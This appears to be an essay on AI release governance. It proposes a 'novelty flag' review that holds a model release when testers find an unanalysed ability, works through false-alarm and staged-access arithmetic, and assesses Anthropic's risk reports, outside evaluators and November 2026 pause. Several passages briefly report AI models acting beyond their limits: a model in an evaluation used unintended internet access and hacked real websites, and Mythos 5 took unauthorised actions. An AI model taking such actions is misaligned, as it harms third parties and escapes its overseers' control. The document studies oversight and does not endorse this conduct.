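A tester who finds an unexpected ability needs somewhere to report it, and somebody has to respond before launch. The people who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off could only offer an opinion, which managers were free to set aside. A formal review could record such a finding as a novelty flag, meaning that a model or ability falls outside what the developer has analysed. The flag would pause the release and start a separate investigation.

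The procedure proposed below borrows from the rules for aircraft, nuclear plants and biological research. It would supplement a developer's fixed checklist.

### Steps of the review

1. **Ask the question.** For every new model, and every update or tool that changes what people can do with one, the review team must answer: "Does this model do anything our analysis did not consider?" The team answers separately for each main use, such as chat, long tasks with software tools, and research inside the company.
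2. **Choose one of three answers.** "Yes" raises a flag. For "no, with evidence", the team must name the closest earlier model, list the differences, and record who explored the new model and for how long. "Not examined" is an acceptable answer, but it does not clear the model for that use.
3. **Check the triggers.** Some events raise a flag whatever the team answered. They include a test score far above the trend, a written concern from any tester, and an outsider's report of a path to harm that the analysis left out. If a test is saturated, meaning that models score too well for it to measure anything more, the answer for that ability becomes "not examined".
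4. **Hold the release.** One named person can do this alone. The board appoints that person, who has no responsibility for sales or launch dates, and only the board can overrule the hold, in writing.
5. **Take a first look.** Within two working days, two people from outside the review team look for an ordinary explanation. They can close the flag only if they find one and write it down.
6. **Investigate fully.** Within 20 working days, specialists in the relevant field work out how the ability could cause harm and what safeguards it needs. The board can extend the deadline once. If it passes without a decision, the developer can offer the model only to a small, approved group.
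7. **Update the list.** If investigators confirm two flags about the same ability within a year, or one that could lead to severe harm, the developer has 90 days to add a threat model, a test and a threshold. Otherwise it must publish its reasons for not doing so.

The answer "not examined" distinguishes a team that never looked from one that searched for weeks. Teams with saturated tests would often give this answer. In 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so those tests no longer gave it a strong argument that the risk was low.

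The trend trigger needs a definition, or people will argue about every good score. A developer could forecast each score from earlier models and compare the surprise with the usual size of its forecasting errors:

*z* = (score − forecast) / typical error

A rule might raise a flag when *z* is above 2. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an ordinary model will exceed that on about 2.3% of tests by chance. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false trigger is:

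1 − 0.977^10 ≈ 21%

To keep this below 15%, the developer would have to raise the cutoff to about 2.15. Adding more tests would require an even higher cutoff, so a developer can't put a sensitive trigger on every test.

The trigger should cover specific tests as well as general ones. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, compares two results for the unreleased Model 2. On a general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, about a month of ordinary progress. On a test of whether models could replace Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. A trigger based only on the general index would probably have missed the larger jump.

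### An imagined model

Suppose a new model passes every listed test for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and automated research. It also takes a general reading test, which includes a section on identifying the author of a passage. The developer forecast a score of 62% on that section, with a typical error of 7 points. The model scores 83%, which is three typical errors above the forecast, so *z* is 3. A tester who used to be a journalist also reports that the model correctly guessed which of her colleagues had written an unsigned article.

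The named person holds the release. For the first look, two staff members collect 100 unpublished notes from 50 volunteers, along with some public writing by each volunteer. The model matches 71 notes to the right author, compared with about two expected from guessing. If it had done no better than guessing, the staff could have concluded that it had seen the earlier test passages in training, and closed the flag.

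The full investigation brings in a forensic linguist and someone who protects journalists' sources. They find that a government could use the model to identify who wrote a leaked memo with only a few pages of each suspect's writing. None of the developer's categories covers this use. It could get informants killed, but the harm would fall well short of the thousands of deaths that OpenAI sets as the threshold for a Tracked Category.

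On the seventeenth working day, the developer releases the model with two safeguards. The model declines to compare anonymous text with the writing of named people, and staff watch for accounts that upload many people's writing. The next model gets the same flag four months later, so the developer has to write a threshold or explain publicly why it won't.

This example is easier than a real case, because whoever wrote it had to think of the ability first. Even after a flag shows that an ability is new, investigators still have to make the hardest judgement, which is whether the ability is dangerous enough to justify a delay.

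### How many flags would be false alarms?

Suppose a developer reviews 40 models or updates a year, and two of them are novel. The review flags 80% of the novel ones and wrongly flags 15% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly novel | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Not novel | 5.7 | 32.3 | 38 |
| Total | 7.3 | 32.7 | 40 |

About 22% of the flags (1.6 of 7.3) are genuine. The share is low because only two of the 40 models are novel, so even a modest error rate among the other 38 produces more false flags than genuine ones. If reviewers wrongly flagged 30% of ordinary models, the genuine share would fall to 12%. If they wrongly flagged 5%, it would rise to 46%.

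A flag is still informative, because it raises the probability that a model is novel from 5% to 22%. If the review doesn't flag the model, the probability falls to 1.2%. But the review misses a novel model about once every two and a half years, so the developer would still need to monitor models after release and be able to withdraw them.

The greater danger is that people stop taking flags seriously. Hospital staff who hear monitors sound all day for no good reason become slower to respond, a problem called alarm fatigue. Seven flags a year would not wear anyone out in that way, but managers would remember how the last few had ended. If 22% of flags are genuine, the chance that five in a row are all false is:

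0.78^5 ≈ 29%

If managers approved half of all flagged models after such a run, the review would stop 0.8 novel models a year instead of 1.6. Even if testers then noticed every novel model, the review would stop only 1.0 a year. A developer therefore gains more from keeping managers' trust in flags than from making testers slightly more sensitive.

A brief first look can reduce the time spent investigating false alarms. Suppose a full investigation takes five people 20 days, and a first look takes two people two days. In the first look, they close 70% of the false alarms and mistakenly close 5% of the genuine flags.

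| Result per year | Full investigation of every flag | First look, then full investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigations | 7.3 | 3.2 |
| Share of those that are genuine | 22% | 47% |
| Staff time | 730 person-days | 352 person-days |
| Total delay to releases | 146 working days | 79 working days |
| Novel models investigated | 1.60 | 1.52 |

The first look halves the staff time and gives investigators a nearly even chance that the model they are investigating is novel. It misses one novel model about every 12 years. About four of the seven flagged releases are delayed by only two days.

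Delay probably matters more to a company than staff time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A full investigation in the review described here takes four weeks. Managers facing that delay would have a strong reason to discourage flags, so the person who can hold a release should not answer to them.

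The figures in this example are invented, and a developer could replace only some of them with measurements. It would learn its false alarm rate within a year or two, because investigators would find out which flags were false. It could not measure the 80% this way, because it would have no count of the novel models that everyone missed.

### What fixed lists do better

A company can be careless in deciding whether a model has a new kind of capability without breaking any visible rule. If its framework requires a certain safeguard for models scoring above a certain level, an outsider who knows the score can tell whether the company kept its promise. It is harder to tell when the company answers that nothing is new and gives evidence, because people can disagree over whether the evidence was good enough.

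Fixed rules also help staff resist commercial pressure. A safety engineer who can point to a written threshold doesn't have to win an argument with the head of product during launch week. Anthropic says its old policy had this effect, which it calls a forcing function. The company developed better classifiers to meet its own standard for chemical and biological weapons, and it switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. The people who did the work say the rule made a difference, though the company might have built the classifiers anyway.

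The company also makes the promise before it knows which model will be inconvenient. Mowshowitz thinks developers have stopped taking such promises seriously. He expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed it even if the model is technically below the line. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release something are good at finding reasons to make exceptions. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, but wants much stronger grounds for it when a launch is pending.

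These are good reasons to keep the list, and to let the novelty review delay a model that passed every listed test but never excuse one that failed. The main risk to the list would then be that managers might agree to drop a category on the grounds that the novelty review would catch the danger anyway, so a developer should have to justify each removal without citing the review.

### From safety levels to arguments

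Anthropic has tried relying more on judgement. Its original policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the safeguards of the next level. The company defined the second and third levels in detail and left the higher ones mostly undefined. In February 2026 it stopped organising its policy around these levels and began to publish arguments about how much risk its models pose.

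Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. For example, the easy biology tests no longer showed that a model was safe, but they didn't show that it was dangerous either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Governments had also moved slowly, and one company alone might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

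Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat their purpose. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its roadmap of safety goals is public but not binding. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

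The ambiguity explains Anthropic's decision to give up a binding promise much less well than the difficulty of meeting the higher levels alone. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards, so the old rule still worked inside the company. The uncertainty mainly made it harder to persuade governments and competitors to act.

The new approach has an advantage for unlisted dangers, because an argument about overall risk can include dangers that no threshold covers. Its drawback, which Anthropic acknowledges, is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. The company thinks third parties should eventually judge whether such arguments are adequate. Until then its own leaders decide, although the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on the risks that other developers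 create anyway.

Anthropic's policy keeps some of its earlier firmness in one situation. If the company has a model past its research automation threshold and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

Mowshowitz, a critic of the change, doubted that Risk Reports would be useful but later wrote that he had been wrong, because they disclose a lot of information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic didn't have to reveal. A company that only had to state which level its model had reached could have kept most of that information private.

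### When the conclusion comes first

Risk Reports resemble safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have used safety cases for decades, but they can fail. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died.

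*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's report on the accident, found that the people who prepared and accepted the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for about 30 years. They treated the work as paperwork to confirm this, and so missed a serious design flaw that had been there for most of that time. Haddon-Cave recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to remind the people writing them to look for danger.

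An AI developer writing about a model it hopes to release has a similar reason to start with the conclusion, and much less experience to rely on than the Nimrod's engineers had. Mowshowitz sees signs of this problem in Anthropic's August report, where he says the company concedes versions of several objections but keeps its conclusions. He also says that Anthropic repeatedly shows in the report that the clearest form of a danger is unlikely, then infers that the whole danger is unlikely.

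Anthropic argued in that report that it would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz replies that the company had failed to notice an evaluation in which a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

He also compares the report's eight pathways to catastrophe to test questions. Machine learning researchers judge a model on examples kept out of its training, because success on examples it has already seen proves little. Anthropic, however, prepared its defences with the eight pathways in mind.

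A developer could correct for this by having outsiders write new pathways, unseen by the staff, after the defences are in place. It could then count how many the defences would stop. If they stopped all of 20 new pathways, the rule for clean results would put the failure rate on similar pathways below about 15%, with 95% confidence. The estimate would cover only pathways that people can think of, but it would be better evidence than a longer discussion of the original eight.

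Anthropic's policy provides some protection against wishful arguments. It requires the company to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and to ask staff for weaknesses they see in each draft report. Anthropic could go a little further in the novelty review by paying someone to write the strongest case against each "no" and attaching it to the answer.

### Outsiders who can leave the list

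Outside reviewers have less reason than the company to want a particular conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the danger from automated research as very low, on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate research. METR objected in its review that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

Something like this happened within the year. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company has since said it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*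 (2026). The February rating may have been right for the model it covered, but a reviewer who watched only for full automation would have missed this speedup.

Anthropic's policy has sensible rules for choosing outside reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on AI developers. They get 30 days to comment and can publish almost anything that isn't confidential. Now that Anthropic says it has met its research automation threshold, any heavily redacted report on the models concerned will need an outside review. The Trust could also have requested an outside review in August, but Mowshowitz notes that it didn't.

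The reviewers' instructions could be broader. The policy requires them to judge whether a report contains enough information to assess "the identified risks" and whether its reasoning is sound, but not to say what the report left out. METR volunteered that information in February, and adding the novelty question to the instructions would require every reviewer to provide it.

Reviewers of a finished document can also arrive too late. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this access. Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a law requiring embedded evaluators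 at other companies too.

Such evaluators can see how staff use a model before anyone reports on it, and they can ask about an odd result on the day it appears. However, they can't stop a release, and six people can follow only part of what a large company does. They could also come to share the company's assumptions after months alongside its staff. Rotating them would help, as would letting any of them raise a novelty flag that automatically holds the release until someone has taken a first look.

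They could also audit the "no" answers, but this would rarely uncover a missed danger. If auditors checked a quarter of the 32.7 unflagged reviews in the earlier example, they would find a novel model only once in ten years. The main benefit would be that review teams knew somebody might read their evidence.

### Limiting access before anyone names a danger

Some precautions, such as staged access, don't depend on a checklist or a novelty flag. The developer first gives a model to a small group, then expands the group as it learns more. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei said the company held Mythos back for four months.

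A small first stage of release limits how much harm a new danger does before staff recognise it. Suppose people use a model a million times a day, an unlisted danger appears in one use in 100,000, and staff need 30 days to recognise it. With a full release, the danger would occur about 300 times in those 30 days. If the developer had limited use to 1% of that level, it would occur about three times.

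But a small stage also has to last long enough. At 1% of full use, the danger would appear on average once every ten days. In a stage of 14 days, the chance of its never appearing would be:

*e*^(−1.4) ≈ 25%

In one in four such releases, staff would see no sign of the danger before expanding access. Even if the danger did appear, they might not recognise it from one or two examples. The calculation also assumes that the first users behave like everyone else. Few companies that maintain important software intend any misuse, which makes them safer partners than the general public but also means that giving them access first is less likely to reveal misuse.

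### The pause of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced three separate precautions at Anthropic:

| What Anthropic is holding back | For how long | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | To keep safeguards in step with the models |
| Pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment |
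| Use of a new frontier model in research to improve later ones | 14 days after training | To try out a limit on how fast AI improves AI |

News coverage sometimes merged the delay in training with the pause in general release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mostly describes the delay, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause. Constantin reports both and adds that some launches slipped as a result. The pause covers "general" release, which seems to leave room for giving a new model to selected users.

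Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused Anthropic's November decision to delay training. In an earlier pause, the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. One of them involved unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Anthropic may extend the current delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

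In a footnote relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), Amodei explained that smaller-scale research was continuing and would recover some of the time lost to the six-week delay. But Nolan reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, which could slow the company for longer than the delay itself.

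ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A single day's trading less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that any delay must be commercially ruinous.

The three measures differ in how they protect against unlisted dangers. The release pause keeps every new model from the general public, whatever the model can do. But the pause ends when the classifiers are good enough, and classifiers mostly detect misuse that someone has already described. A model with an unlisted ability would therefore become available once Anthropic had dealt with the listed ones. Outsiders also can't tell when the classifiers are good enough unless Anthropic says how good they must be.

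The 14-day wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, so nobody has to identify a danger first. It gives staff time to study a model before the model influences its successors, but doesn't restrict other internal uses. Two weeks would be enough for the first look in the procedure above but not for a full investigation. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days if the wait is set by law, which would be enough for both. Either wait is useful only if someone spends it looking for what the listed tests don't cover.

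Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". Amodei answers that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to proceed safely. They disagree about how much caution is enough. All three measures are also voluntary, so the company that adopted them can end them.

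Amodei's proposals for Congress would make some of this binding. Government agencies could block the training or release of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though someone would again have to choose the capabilities in advance. Companies would also have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. The novelty question would fit well in that assessment, because staff would have to answer it for each model before it was in use.
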